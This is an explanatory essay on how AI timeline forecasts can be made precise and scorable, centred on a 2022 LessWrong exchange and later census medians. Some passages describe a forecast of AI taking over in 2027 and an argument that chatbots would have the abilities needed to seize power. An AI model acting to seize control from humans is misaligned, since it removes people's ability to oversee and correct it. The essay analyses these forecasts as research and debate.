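# How near-term AI timeline forecasts are made checkable, and why claims about "the median LessWrong view" are hard to test

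## What a forecast must state before anyone can check it

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Most people have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term commonly used loosely to mean AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Researchers, company heads and forecasting websites publish such forecasts. People who predict that these forecasts will soon look foolish are also making a forecast.

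Much of the argument about AI timelines takes place on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. Many of its users expect AGI within decades, and some expect it much sooner. To test these expectations, or a critic's claim that they will fail, people must first specify the event, the date, whose view is being tested and what would count against it. Users disputed all four in a December 2022 exchange about "the median less wrong timeline".

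### Rewriting "AGI is a few years away"

People who say "AGI is a few years away" usually mean something by it, but they would have to make several parts of the claim more specific before it could be proven wrong. The definition of AGI needs the most work.

LessWrong's index page *AI Timelines* covers the time until human-level AI, until AI beats particular benchmarks, and until someone can simulate a mouse-level intelligence. The term "AGI" is narrower but still ambiguous. In a comment on *Quick polls on AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, and remarked that some people already apply the word to o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The reader and those people might agree on everything that o3 can and cannot do, and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

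Decision analysis, the discipline that helps organisations choose under uncertainty, has a check for whether a question is clear. The textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (SmartOrg, 2021) describes an imaginary clairvoyant who can answer any question about the future accurately but has no expertise or analytical skill. A question is clear if the clairvoyant can answer it without first asking what the questioner meant. In the textbook's example, the clairvoyant, if asked about a company's production costs in 2010, would first need to know whether to use today's dollars or 2010 dollars, whether to include depreciation and fixed costs, and what to assume about changes in technology. Ronald Howard, a founder of the discipline, calls this kind of check the clarity test. According to his *Decision Analysis* (1988), its purpose is to define what a statement is about, whatever anyone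 then claims about it.

"Will there be AGI by 2030?" fails the clairvoyant test badly. Before answering, the clairvoyant would need to know whether physical work counts, whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, whether one system must do everything, whether it may cost more than the human, and whether a laboratory prototype is enough. An invented definition might require a single AI system on public sale to complete at least 95 of 100 assignments, drawn at random by organisers from the real workload of remote office jobs, to a standard that employers would accept from competent staff. This still doesn't specify which employers set the standard or how long the assignments are. SmartOrg warns that the test is surprisingly hard to pass, and that the problem gets worse when comparing answers from different people.

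A forecast must also state a date. Someone who said "a few years away" in 2022 can say it again in 2026 without contradicting the earlier forecast, because the phrase sets no deadline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run forecasting competitions since the 1980s. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe the off-on-timing defence, in which the forecaster says the event did not happen but eventually will, and the close-call defence, in which the forecaster says it almost happened. A fixed deadline, such as 31 December 2030, rules out the first, and written rules about what counts as success rule out most uses of the second.

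### Why the forecast needs a number

The loose sentence also gives no probability. "Is a few years away" might express near certainty or a hunch, and hedged wording does not fix this. *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (Wall Street Journal, 2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the classic example. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked his colleagues what they had understood by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

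The pattern also appears outside intelligence work. When SmartOrg asked executives in its seminars to assign probability ranges to everyday words, it regularly found people whose ranges did not overlap. For example, one person might put "unlikely" at 20 to 30% and another at under 5%. SmartOrg admits that the exercise was informal, but Tetlock and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, also report that "might happen" can mean anything from 0.1 to 0.9 depending on context.

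A vague claim that is compatible with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9 cannot be shown to be wrong. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, applies this point to Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastwards could set off a nationalist backlash in Russia. Tetlock argues that nobody can know whether Friedman is a good forecaster, because commentators who write this way don't specify conditions, a time frame or a likelihood. When Tetlock's team invited well-known commentators to enter a competition with explicit probabilities, more than 90% declined.

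Numerical forecasts are simple to score. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 75% scores (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625, and a forecast of 25% scores 0.0625. Between 2011 and 2013, IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, used this rule to compare five research teams on more than 200 questions about matters such as oil prices and changes of government. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, whose best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

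That record should count for less when the forecast is about AGI, because IARPA's forecasters answered hundreds of questions and learned from the results, whereas a forecaster of AGI waits years for a single outcome. Giving a number makes a claim scorable, but the number may still be poor. Tetlock makes this point about intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way, where he would commit only to a probability between 0.0001 and 0.9999. The sceptical commenter on *Quick polls on AI timelines* feels the same about AGI and has "absolutely no idea" how to arrive at a median year.

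One outcome does not settle whether a probability was right. An online prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down the Obama health-care law. The court upheld it, and a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Gardner object that the market had also given a 25% chance that the law would survive. The outcome still counts somewhat against the forecast. A likelihood ratio measures how much by comparing how probable the outcome was under that forecast with how probable it was under a rival one.

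### Whose forecast, and who decides

A forecast must state whose view it is. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which it described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. The event and date are unusually definite for this field, though "expect" does not give a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that it is fair to attribute the prediction to the chief executive Dario Amodei, his colleague Jack Clark and the company itself, but not to infer that most employees share it.

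Even a named individual's forecast can be misattributed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked together on the scenario *AI 2027* but hold different views on dates. Their group's website displayed a forecast that used Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, reported it as Kokotajlo's. The group corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) and changed the default. Attributing a forecast to a whole community is harder. A community median is the middle answer among the people someone chose to count, so it depends on that choice and on the wording of the question.

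Finally, someone has to judge the outcome. Forecasters call the written rules for doing so "resolution criteria", and good ones specify who judges, what evidence counts and how to handle edge cases. Writing them is slow. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe both writing varied, difficult questions and resolving them accurately as laborious, and built a system of AI research agents to do both. The system produced 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later.

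With every repair in place, the loose sentence becomes something like this:

> On 1 October 2026, forecaster A gives a 55% probability that by 31 December 2030 a single AI system on public sale will have completed at least 95 of 100 assignments that organisers drew at random from remote office jobs, to a standard the employers accept. Three judges chosen jointly by A and her critics will rule on the published records by 31 March 2031. If nobody has run the trial, the answer is no.

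It is much uglier than the original, and A can now be wrong about it in public.

### Median, mean and mode

Forecaster A's 55% is one reading from a fuller opinion. Asked when the event will happen, she would spread her probability over many years, giving more to some than to others. That spread is a probability distribution. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that she puts all of it on six years:

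| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 30% | 40% |
| 2030 | 15% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2045 | 15% | 90% |
| 2060 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, 2028. The median is the year by which the running total reaches one half, 2030. The mean weights each year by its probability and adds up the results:

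0.10 × 2027 + 0.30 × 2028 + 0.15 × 2030 + 0.20 × 2035 + 0.15 × 2045 + 0.10 × 2060 ≈ 2035

The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution has a long tail. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, and those late years raise the mean a lot, the median a little and the mode not at all. Speaking in 2026, forecaster A could honestly say that AGI is two years away (the mode), four (the median) or nine (the mean). Although she thinks 2028 is the most likely year, she puts a 60% probability on AGI not having arrived by the end of it.

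*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a LessWrong post from spring 2026, discusses this ambiguity. Its author first assumed that people who speak of a two-year timeline are referring to the mean, then noticed that a forecast has no finite mean if it allows that AGI may never come, perhaps because of a catastrophe or an indefinite government ban. If the last row of the table is changed from 2060 to "never", there is no year to multiply by its probability of 0.10. One can treat "never" as infinitely far off, which makes the mean infinite, or leave the mean undefined. Even a 1% chance of "never" has this effect. The median stays at 2030 in this example, and it would still be a year unless "never" had at least half of the probability.

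One solution is the conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where AGI arrives. But this mean can move earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful about AGI. In the altered table, Forecaster A is more doubtful than before, yet her conditional mean is 2032.6, earlier than her original mean of 2035.

The post's author guesses that most people intend the median, since forecasting sites and surveys that define their measure usually choose it. At least one reader replied that they usually think of the mode, and noted that this makes timelines look shorter. The author advises naming the measure occasionally and stating any serious probability of "never" next to the year.

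### What precision costs

Wording a forecast carefully enough to check can make it less useful, because the events that are easiest to check are rarely the ones people care about. Bosse and colleagues faced this problem in generating forecasting questions automatically. Earlier attempts had relied on regularly published data such as weather and stock prices, which settle every question clearly but limit how varied and useful the questions can be.

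Forecaster A's event has the same weakness. If AI systems could do all remote office work by 2029 but nobody had paid for the trial, the judges would have to answer no. A system might also pass the trial and change very little because employers cannot fit it into their business. A stricter threshold would cause other distortions. If the event required that AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, the date would depend on the last few jobs. These include some that the law or customers reserve for humans, which are poor evidence of how capable the systems are.

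People who plan around AGI often care about a different threshold, such as the point at which AI systems could seize control from humans if their aims were bad. Knowing that date would let researchers work out how long they have to find safeguards. But the threshold fails the clairvoyance test, and informed observers could disagree for years about whether the world had passed it. A forecaster may reasonably choose this question over a more precise one that doesn't matter, although the forecast will never get a clear verdict.

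Splitting a vague question into narrower ones helps to some extent. The commenter on *Quick polls on AI timelines* thought the poll's term "crazy" was so vague that it would need to be split into several questions before it could support a true forecast. SmartOrg recommends that businesses do the same with an uncertain profit, dividing it into a rival's bid and their own costs and having the people who know each part estimate it. But profit can be calculated from the bid and the costs, while no agreed formula determines from a set of test results whether AGI has been reached. Each narrow event is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the forecast is about, and the losing side can always reply that the proxy was a bad one.

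Tetlock and colleagues note that theorists in psychology have plenty of room to decide afterwards what was a fair test. They propose that opponents agree, before the data come in, which results would lead each side to revise its view. For AI timelines, that means agreeing how much a proxy should count as evidence while both sides still expect it to support them.

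## The 2022 argument over the "median less wrong timeline"

In December 2022 Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong user who had offered that April to bet against short AI timelines, wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he now expected transformative AI much sooner than before. He used the term to mean, roughly, AI that pushes world economic growth far above anything on record. One reason for the change was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released days earlier. Another was that almost everyone else seemed to be shortening their timelines too.

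One commenter under the post, who had not changed their view, asked how many people with long timelines were still around. They said their own timelines were "much, much longer" than the average user's, with significant weight on "never", although they had not modelled them explicitly. They also said the next few years would be interesting, as the "median less wrong timeline" clashed with reality. Kokotajlo took this last remark as a prediction, and the two spent the rest of the exchange trying to work out what would make it true.

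### From a remark to a demand for a retraction

Kokotajlo began with a question. In August 2021 he had published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story that starts in 2022 and ends with AI assistants doing serious paid work, and he asked the commenter which parts of it they disagreed with. (He later graded the story himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.)

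The commenter went through it year by year, warning that these were unpolished thoughts. They found the predictions "pretty sane overall" but thought Kokotajlo had too easily dismissed two possible barriers: getting AI to work across many domains and to behave coherently over long periods. Their sharpest objection was to the 2024 prediction that "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for systems that split a job among many calls to a language model, would do impressive things but not reliably. The commenter doubted that such tools would be effective at any task on their own.

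Some of the commenter's objections were misreadings. The commenter complained that 2022 was nearly over and no GPT model could order them a USB stick, but Kokotajlo pointed out that he had only described people dreaming of this. The commenter also objected to a hundredfold fall in hardware costs by 2025, when Kokotajlo had projected a tenfold fall from hardware and another tenfold gain from better algorithms. Kokotajlo said that in 2021 he had disagreed with the commenter about how much AI propaganda would sway the public, but that by 2022 he had probably come to agree. The two still disagreed about autonomy, since Kokotajlo expected an AI to be able to order the USB stick by 2024.

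He then returned to the original remark and said that if 2026 looked more or less like his story, he would be saying that AGI was very near. He reasoned that since the commenter had predicted a clash, they must expect the real 2026 to look quite different. He asked how, and guessed that they expected AI still to be unable to do things like buy USB sticks.

The commenter replied that they roughly agreed with his predictions but expected a smaller economic impact, with many headlines and no large changes that mattered. Their main objection was "I simply don't see why AGI would follow soon from your 2026 world."

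Kokotajlo replied that in that case they should retract the claim about the median. He could not speak for all of LessWrong, but he believed his timelines were shorter than the median user's. A world that looked much as he had predicted would not embarrass people who expected AGI later than he did.

The commenter partly retracted the statement, saying that it had been vague, that they had not expected anyone to take it literally, and that they should have made that clearer. But they also said that Kokotajlo himself had turned "a few years" into 2026 and "the median less wrong view" into his own view. Kokotajlo stood by both decisions.

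His claim about the date was well supported. "The next few years", written in December 2022, easily includes 2026, and the commenter had discussed the story's version of 2026 at length without objecting to it as a deadline. Using himself to represent the whole site is harder to defend.

### One forecaster as a stand-in for the site

Kokotajlo had a practical reason to use his own view, since nobody in the thread had a figure for the median. The participants who gave dates were far apart. One had a median between 2032 and 2042, another insisted on transformative AI by 2028, and Barnett's median was later than either. The closest thing to an estimate of the community's view was a line in Kokotajlo's story, where by 2023 almost half of "the AI risk community" thinks some point of no return will probably come by 2030. That would put the community median shortly after 2030, but it was a 2021 guess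 about a group that only partly overlaps with LessWrong. Kokotajlo's own view was at least written down, and he told the commenter that his median when he wrote the story had been about 2029.

He infers that if the years up to 2026 do not contradict his own expectation of AGI around 2029, they do not contradict a community that expects it later. Similarly, if nobody can say at 8:55 that a traveller who expects the bus at 9:00 is wrong, nobody can say it of a traveller who expects the bus at 9:30.

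This comparison works only if both forecasts are about the same event. Kokotajlo had in mind AI that could greatly accelerate AI research or take over the world, and he said it need not be able to control robots. Barnett defined his date by economic growth, and said AI could become general and dangerous well before it met that standard. Another user urged him to forecast the date of serious risk instead. Nobody established which event the median LessWrong user had in mind. A user who named a later year than Kokotajlo might have been forecasting something harder, such as AI that can do all physical work, and still have expected more progress than he did over the next few years.

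The inference also requires "clash" to mean that people expected AGI too early. If the bus comes at 8:56, the traveller who said 9:30 made the larger mistake, and the other traveller's small error doesn't excuse it. In context, the commenter clearly meant "too early", because their own timelines were much longer. Kokotajlo also read the remark that way.

The commenter later used the word differently. They said the magnitude of the impact Kokotajlo predicted would clash with reality, but the general shape of his view would not. His inference does not cover this version of the claim, because people with shorter AGI timelines need not expect larger economic effects by 2026. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that the new AI products had not yet accelerated world economic growth. A user who expected AGI in 2040 could have expected a larger economic effect than that from ordinary business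 software.

Neither of them raised a smaller problem, which is that a shorter median does not guarantee a higher probability in every early year. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2029 but puts only 5% on AGI by the end of 2026, while another has a median of 2040 but is less certain overall and puts 10% on it. If AGI has not arrived by then, that outcome counts slightly more against the second forecaster, who gave it 90%, than against the first, who gave it 95%. The difference is too small to support the commenter's claim, but it shows that comparing medians is not quite enough to tell whose forecast did worse.

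Kokotajlo was an unusual representative in other ways. He had seen non-public work at OpenAI, although he says that most of his shift towards shorter timelines since 2021 came from public information. His story also described only one path through the future, and he had introduced it by saying that he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. A departure from the story would therefore not by itself refute his timeline, let alone anyone else's. His view was a reasonable proxy for checking whether the absence of AGI in 2026 would embarrass the site, but a poor one for what LessWrong users expected the world to look like in the meantime.

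### Why 2026 could not settle the main dispute

The commenter accepted most of the story, and the largest remaining disagreement was about 2027 and after. Kokotajlo had drafted a chapter on 2027 in which AI takes over, but he never finished or published it, and he told the commenter he wished he'd had the nerve to do so. In the thread he gave a version of the argument that he called hasty and incomplete.

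His argument rested mainly on AI research. Laboratories steadily produce better algorithms, and he thought that the coding and research assistants in his 2026 scenario could automate large parts of that work. Even without full automation, a substantial speed-up would bring the next tier of improvements, which would speed up the work again. He also considered the abilities that an AI would need to seize power, citing a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and concluded that the scenario's chatbots would have them. He struggled to name any important ability that would still be missing. The best candidate was controlling robots in messy surroundings, but he did not think AI needed that to accelerate research or take over.

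The commenter could reject all of this and still agree with Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like. At the end of that year, Kokotajlo would say that AGI was very near and the commenter would disagree, though both would be describing the same chatbots.

Some invented numbers show how a bystander could learn little from the year the two of them had chosen and get nearly all of the useful evidence later. Suppose Kokotajlo's view gives a 60% chance that the world of 2026 broadly resembles his story, and the commenter's view gives 50%. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, and a bystander who began with equal confidence in the two views would move to about 55% for Kokotajlo's. Suppose also that, given this outcome, Kokotajlo's view gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and the commenter's gives 5%. If AGI arrives by then, the bystander moves from 55% to about 95%. If it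 does not, they fall to about 20%.

In a note under *What 2026 looks like*, written after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said he suspected that many people with timelines of more than 20 years had found the story roughly right, without noticing that such a world would be strong evidence of upheaval to come. He therefore stated that he had meant the story to continue with an AI takeover in 2027 and a "singularity", or runaway technological change, between 2027 and 2029.

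One reader objected at once. This reader expected AGI in the mid-2030s and thought it absurd that AI could build a Dyson swarm, a vast fleet of solar collectors around the Sun, within eight years. Kokotajlo asked for other disagreements, "ideally about what'll happen by 2026". The reader replied with doubts about self-replicating machines and how fast events would escalate, and the discussion turned to the thermodynamics of dismantling Mercury. This exchange also produced nothing to check in 2026.

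The year could still be a useful test. Kokotajlo's argument for 2027 depended on AI having no important abilities left to acquire. The commenter could name abilities they considered essential to AGI and predict that no AI would have them by 2026. Kokotajlo's case would then be stronger if those abilities appeared by that year and weaker if they didn't.

The commenter's "roughly agree" also overstated the agreement. In Kokotajlo's story, AI assistants successfully do economically serious work in 2026. The commenter had just said they fundamentally disagreed that such tools would do any task autonomously, and had predicted that attempts to use AI for real-world tasks would keep failing. Kokotajlo based his demand for a retraction on the conciliatory summary. The detailed critique contained a real dispute about 2026, though with his story rather than with the site's median.

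### Three predictions and the trouble with their terms

Kokotajlo asked what the blockers were, meaning the important skills that no AI would have by 2026. The commenter replied with three predictions. None has its own date, so the deadline has to come from Kokotajlo's question. Kokotajlo objected that the terms in the predictions would still allow goalpost-moving, and asked what several of those terms meant.

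| What the commenter predicted | What Kokotajlo asked | What the commenter answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will use AI unsupervised where correctness matters, with fully automated access to money or computing infrastructure. Existing exceptions, such as choosing an advert from a database, allow a very constrained set of actions, and this will remain so. | What counts as a domain where correctness matters, or as a very constrained set of actions? Would an assistant that browses the internet and buys things on Amazon with the user's permission violate the prediction? | In spam filtering, some errors are acceptable and no single one can sink the business. In ordering all the inputs for a factory, one stupid mistake could stop production. |
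| Applications will stay in a "twilight of almost working": promising, but not actually deployed. The economic impact will remain small. | Do the story's shopping assistant and video-game companion count as not fully working? Will there be prototypes but no such chatbot with more than, say, 100,000 daily paying users? Doesn't Copilot already work? | Copilot is not autonomous, and the evidence that it raises productivity may be no more than programmers' own reports. The commenter did not take up the figure of 100,000. |
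| AI will not manage tasks that need a long attention span or trade off several complicated objectives. People will use it for short, self-contained tasks, each in a separate session. | Is a long attention span 1,000 forward passes, or a million? What counts as trading off several objectives, and why doesn't ChatGPT already qualify? | Finding the best deal on a named laptop is plausible. Replacing a laptop whenever a sufficiently better one comes out at a good price, with direct access to the user's bank account and no supervision, is not. The commenter gave no length. |

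The factory example does much to clarify the prediction about unsupervised use, because it explains why some errors matter more than others and describes a job that an observer could look for. But the general phrase could still become circular. If a retailer let an AI reorder stock with nobody checking, a defender of the prediction could say that the retailer must be able to tolerate mistakes, or it would not have done so. To prevent this, the two would have had to list the domains in advance and say how many companies had to be using AI in them. The prediction also depends on what people will permit. Firms might refuse to give a very capable AI control of their money, or hand control to a bad one because it was cheap, so the outcome would be weaker evidence about ability than either side might like.

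Copilot, GitHub's tool for suggesting code, raised a similar problem with the word "autonomous". The commenter called it a productivity tool because a human is closely involved in everything it does. Another user replied that the distinction didn't matter, because people were already connecting similar models to software that ran their output. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, ran its generated code against test cases, and dozens of people were giving OpenAI's models access to a computer's command line. These examples show that a tool could easily be turned into an agent. They don't contradict the prediction about unsupervised use, because failing a test case in a programming contest has almost no consequences.

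Kokotajlo's 100,000 daily paying users would have been a useful threshold for the prediction about applications that almost work. An observer could check it, though it is imperfect because people also pay for entertainment that does no useful work. The prediction of "small" economic impact had no threshold. If the measure was world economic growth, the prediction could hardly distinguish the two views, since Kokotajlo's story also had no acceleration by 2026. If it was AI companies' revenue or the number of jobs automated, the two probably did disagree, but neither proposed a figure.

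The prediction about attention spans had the widest range of possible meanings. A forward pass is one run of the model's network, and a chatbot needs roughly one for each word or part of a word it writes. A thousand forward passes produce a page or two, which ChatGPT could already write in 2022, and a million would fill several long novels. The prediction could therefore have been false when it was made or have held for years. Neither side suggested measuring the task by how long it would take a skilled person, which would have given them a common scale.

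The laptop example was much better because it involves an instruction that stays in force for years, a judgement about value, access to money and no supervision. Kokotajlo had guessed that buying a USB stick would be the main visible difference between their expectations, but the commenter now conceded that an AI could plausibly find the best deal on a laptop the user had named. The easy shopping task therefore almost no longer tested their disagreement, and their expectations still differed only on the hard one. The hard task needed another rule, because "you'll be able to" could mean that the technology works or that a bank and a shop allow it, and those might happen years apart.

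### Whether the commenter owed a retraction

The commenter's best defence is that a loose remark can express a real expectation. They thought that people on the site had become too excited and that the coming years would disappoint them. Someone can believe this without knowing when the disappointment will come or which product will fail. To make the claim precise, Kokotajlo asked the commenter to find faults in one man's story. When they found fewer than expected, Kokotajlo treated the original belief as withdrawn.

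In the introduction to the story, he had also asked anyone who later held its errors against his judgement to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. This is a fair way to compare two forecasters, but a reader can have good reason to think a forecast expects too much without being able to write a better one. If a site's users listen only to people with detailed models, they will also hear less from those who doubt that such models are possible.

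Kokotajlo's best argument is that almost no outcome could have proved the remark wrong. If AI had stalled by 2026, the commenter could have said that reality had clashed with the site's timelines. If AI had advanced as Kokotajlo described, the commenter could have said that they agreed with the general shape and had only doubted the impact. The remark also made other people look foolish at no risk to the commenter. Kokotajlo had risked much more embarrassment by publishing five years of specific predictions, and he kept offering the commenter examples that could prove either of them wrong.

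His own terms were not fixed either. He never said how closely 2026 had to resemble his story to look "more or less" like it, and calling AGI "very near" set no deadline, though his remarks about 2027 came close to one. A milestone in the story had already shown how this could go wrong. He had placed expert-level play at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero did well at it in 2022. He admitted that he had overestimated the difficulty, but agreed with the commenter that Cicero's success was little evidence about general reasoning because the program was so specialised. Neither of them thought the early result changed the answer to the main question much.

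On balance, he was right to ask the commenter to retract the claim as worded. The commenter had predicted that the median view would run into trouble, but then could not name anything that might happen in the next four years that would count against a view with shorter timelines. A narrower claim would have kept more of what they meant. They could have predicted that LessWrong users, asked an identical question about AGI in 2022 and again at the end of 2026, would give a median year at least ten years later the second time. That prediction would not depend on Kokotajlo's story, but testing it would require someone to survey the users.

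## What surveys of LessWrong users found

LessWrong holds an irregular community census, a long questionnaire that a volunteer posts on the site and anyone can fill in. The "2022" census opened on 30 January 2023, after the argument had ended, and its organiser, a user called Screwtape, posted the results on 8 March, according to the dates in *Surveys*, the site's index of such posts. The median answer for the year of the singularity was 2042.5, a figure nobody could have looked up in December 2022.

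### What anyone could have known in December 2022

By late 2022, the last well-attended LessWrong census was six years old. In 2016, 3,083 people took part, and their median year for the singularity was later than 2060. For five surveys in a row, a quarter of respondents had named 2150 or later. A 2017 census drew about 300 responses, and an attempted revival in 2020 drew 61. In November 2022, a user posted to ask whether there would be a census that year. Anyone who took "the median less wrong timeline" to mean the median from the 2016 census would have had a date at least 17 years later than the one users gave a few weeks afterwards.

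*Poll results on AGI*, which Niclas Kupper posted on 10 December 2022, summarises a smaller poll that ran on the site that autumn. Over a month, 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements. Three quarters agreed that corporate or academic laboratories would probably build AGI before any state did. An interim summary divided voters by whether they agreed that the probability of AGI before 2040 was above 50%. Those who agreed also tended to think that by 2035 an AGI would need less computing power than PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, while those who disagreed tended to put the chance of an AI takeover below 15%. Voters could only agree, disagree or pass on each statement, so the poll cannot produce a median forecast year for AGI.

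That leaves 2042.5 as the best estimate for December 2022. The census took place close to the time of the argument, since 172 of its 186 responses arrived in the first week, and both came after ChatGPT's release. Only 135 people answered the singularity question. If they had been a random sample of users, the true median would probably fall between about the 42nd and 58th percentiles of their answers, well within the middle half, which ran from 2035 to 2060. But they were not a random sample. Screwtape had deliberately announced the census only on LessWrong, and turnout was low.

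Later censuses offer some reassurance:

| Census | Opened | Respondents | First quartile | Median year of singularity | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 January 2023 | 186 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2 December 2023 | 558 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 279 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

Survey turnout tripled and then halved, but the middle of the distribution of answers hardly changed. Screwtape began another census on 7 December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January 2026, but the index on LessWrong still listed no results in June 2026.

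So there was a community median for this question, at least in the sense that repeated surveys gave nearly the same result. That median is also a baseline for the narrower claim that the 2022 commenter could have made. For that claim to be true, the median at the end of 2026 would have to be 2052.5 or later. By the end of 2024, it had instead moved two and a half years earlier.

### One census, two medians

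In 2023 Screwtape added a question to the LessWrong census about the year by which AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median of 425 answers was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. In the same census, 397 people answered the singularity question, with a median of 2040 and quartiles of 2033 and 2060, so at least three quarters of their answers were later than the 2030 median for expert tasks. Someone could make LessWrong's timelines look shorter or longer by choosing which median to quote.

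Part of this gap reflects a real difference between the events. A person can expect AI to match experts in 2030 and still think that factories, laboratories and laws will delay runaway change for another ten years. But part of it probably comes from the wording. The user who suggested the new question wanted to ask about "all tasks that expert human knowledge workers currently do", but the census omitted the word "all". Without it, the question can mean that AI does some of the things experts do, which was arguably true already. Thirty-one people named 2023 or an earlier year. Screwtape conceded that they had a point about the wording and recalculated the results without their answers. The first quartile moved from 2026 to 2027, and the median stayed at 2030.

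The two questions also asked for different kinds of answer. In the version that Screwtape carried over from 2023 into the 2024 draft, the singularity question asked people to assume that a singularity happens and give the year it is equally likely to come before or after. That year is a median, conditional on a singularity happening. The question about experts' tasks had no such instruction, so some people may have given their mode instead, which is usually earlier.

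Because the singularity question asks respondents to assume that a singularity will happen, their answers can hide a lot of doubt about whether it will. Suppose one user is sure that a singularity will come and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Another sees a 60% chance that it never comes, a 20% chance that it comes by 2040 and a 20% chance that it comes later. Both should write 2040. Someone who, like the 2022 commenter, put significant weight on "never" would either give a year and look like an ordinary forecaster or leave the answer blank, as people were instructed to do if they found a singularity too unlikely to consider. In 2023, 161 of the 558 respondents gave no usable year. When Screwtape was preparing the next census, a reader pointed out that people might also leave the answer blank because they were bored or had forgotten the question, and Screwtape agreed to have doubters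 write something like "N/A" instead.

The mean of the singularity answers is close to useless. All 397 answers average to about 2051. When Screwtape removed six answers that were years in the past, the mean rose to 2071. Removing another eight, all of 2500 or later, lowered it to 2059. The median was 2040 every time. The six past answers must have averaged around the year 700 to shift the mean that far, so at least some of them were jokes or slips. In the 2022 census, a single answer of one million pulled the mean to the year 9476.

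The first quartile for experts' tasks was 2026, so roughly a quarter of those who answered expected AI to reach that level by the end of 2026 or thought it already had. The 2022 claim that LessWrong's timelines would soon clash with reality could fairly apply to this group, but the group is a minority and the claim was about the median.

One AI question in the 2023 census has a clear outcome. Screwtape asked for the probability that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024, and the median of 471 answers was 60%. OpenAI released it in August 2025, which gives the median answer a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%. This is slight evidence that users expected AI developments too soon, but the question was also partly about what OpenAI would call its next product. When Screwtape proposed a similar question for the following census, a reader asked what would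 happen if OpenAI released "o2" instead and never used the name GPT-5.

### Who fills in the census

"The median LessWrong user" suggests a regular contributor. Most people who answer the census are nothing of the sort:

| How 2023 respondents used the site | Share |
|---|---|
| Read it without ever registering an account | 22.6% |
| Had an account but had never posted anything | 19.9% |
| Had commented but never written a post | 22.2% |
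| Had written posts, none with a front-page tag | 11.8% |
| Had written at least one post with a front-page tag | 23.5% |

The median respondent had 20 karma, the score users earn from other people's votes. Screwtape's post of the results received 150 points alone. The median respondent spent ten minutes a day on the site and had found it five years earlier. About a third worked in or studied practical computing, and 15.6% were in AI.

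Even so, active users are heavily over-represented. In 2024, 27% of respondents said they had written a front-page post. Screwtape did not believe this was true of LessWrong's users in general and attributed it to who takes surveys. When the same census asked respondents whether they considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, fewer than half said yes, 42% chose "sorta", and 12% said no. The census median therefore describes a mixture of the site's writers and its wider readership, and the proportions change from year to year. People without accounts made up 12.6% of respondents in the 2022 census and 22.6% in the next.

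This would not matter much if lurkers and authors had the same timelines. Screwtape's summaries combine everyone's answers about the singularity, so they can't be used to compare the two groups. Screwtape also releases the individual answers of people who consent, which would make it possible to separate the groups, but the sample of authors would be small. In the 2022 census, only 49 respondents had written a front-page post, and about a third of all respondents asked to be left out of the public file.

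### Posters, researchers and the people they trust

People who talk about LessWrong's view often mean that of its frequent posters. The best evidence on them is older than the 2022 argument. In August 2020, users posted their timelines in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, drawing full probability distributions with Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought. A distribution gives far more information than a single year. But *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* reports that there were only 14 of them, and each user chose what to forecast. One used a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus, roughly a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. Another forecast transformative AI and remarked, "I am aware that my timelines are shorter than most". People who draw a distribution and defend it in public may also differ from those who only write on the site.

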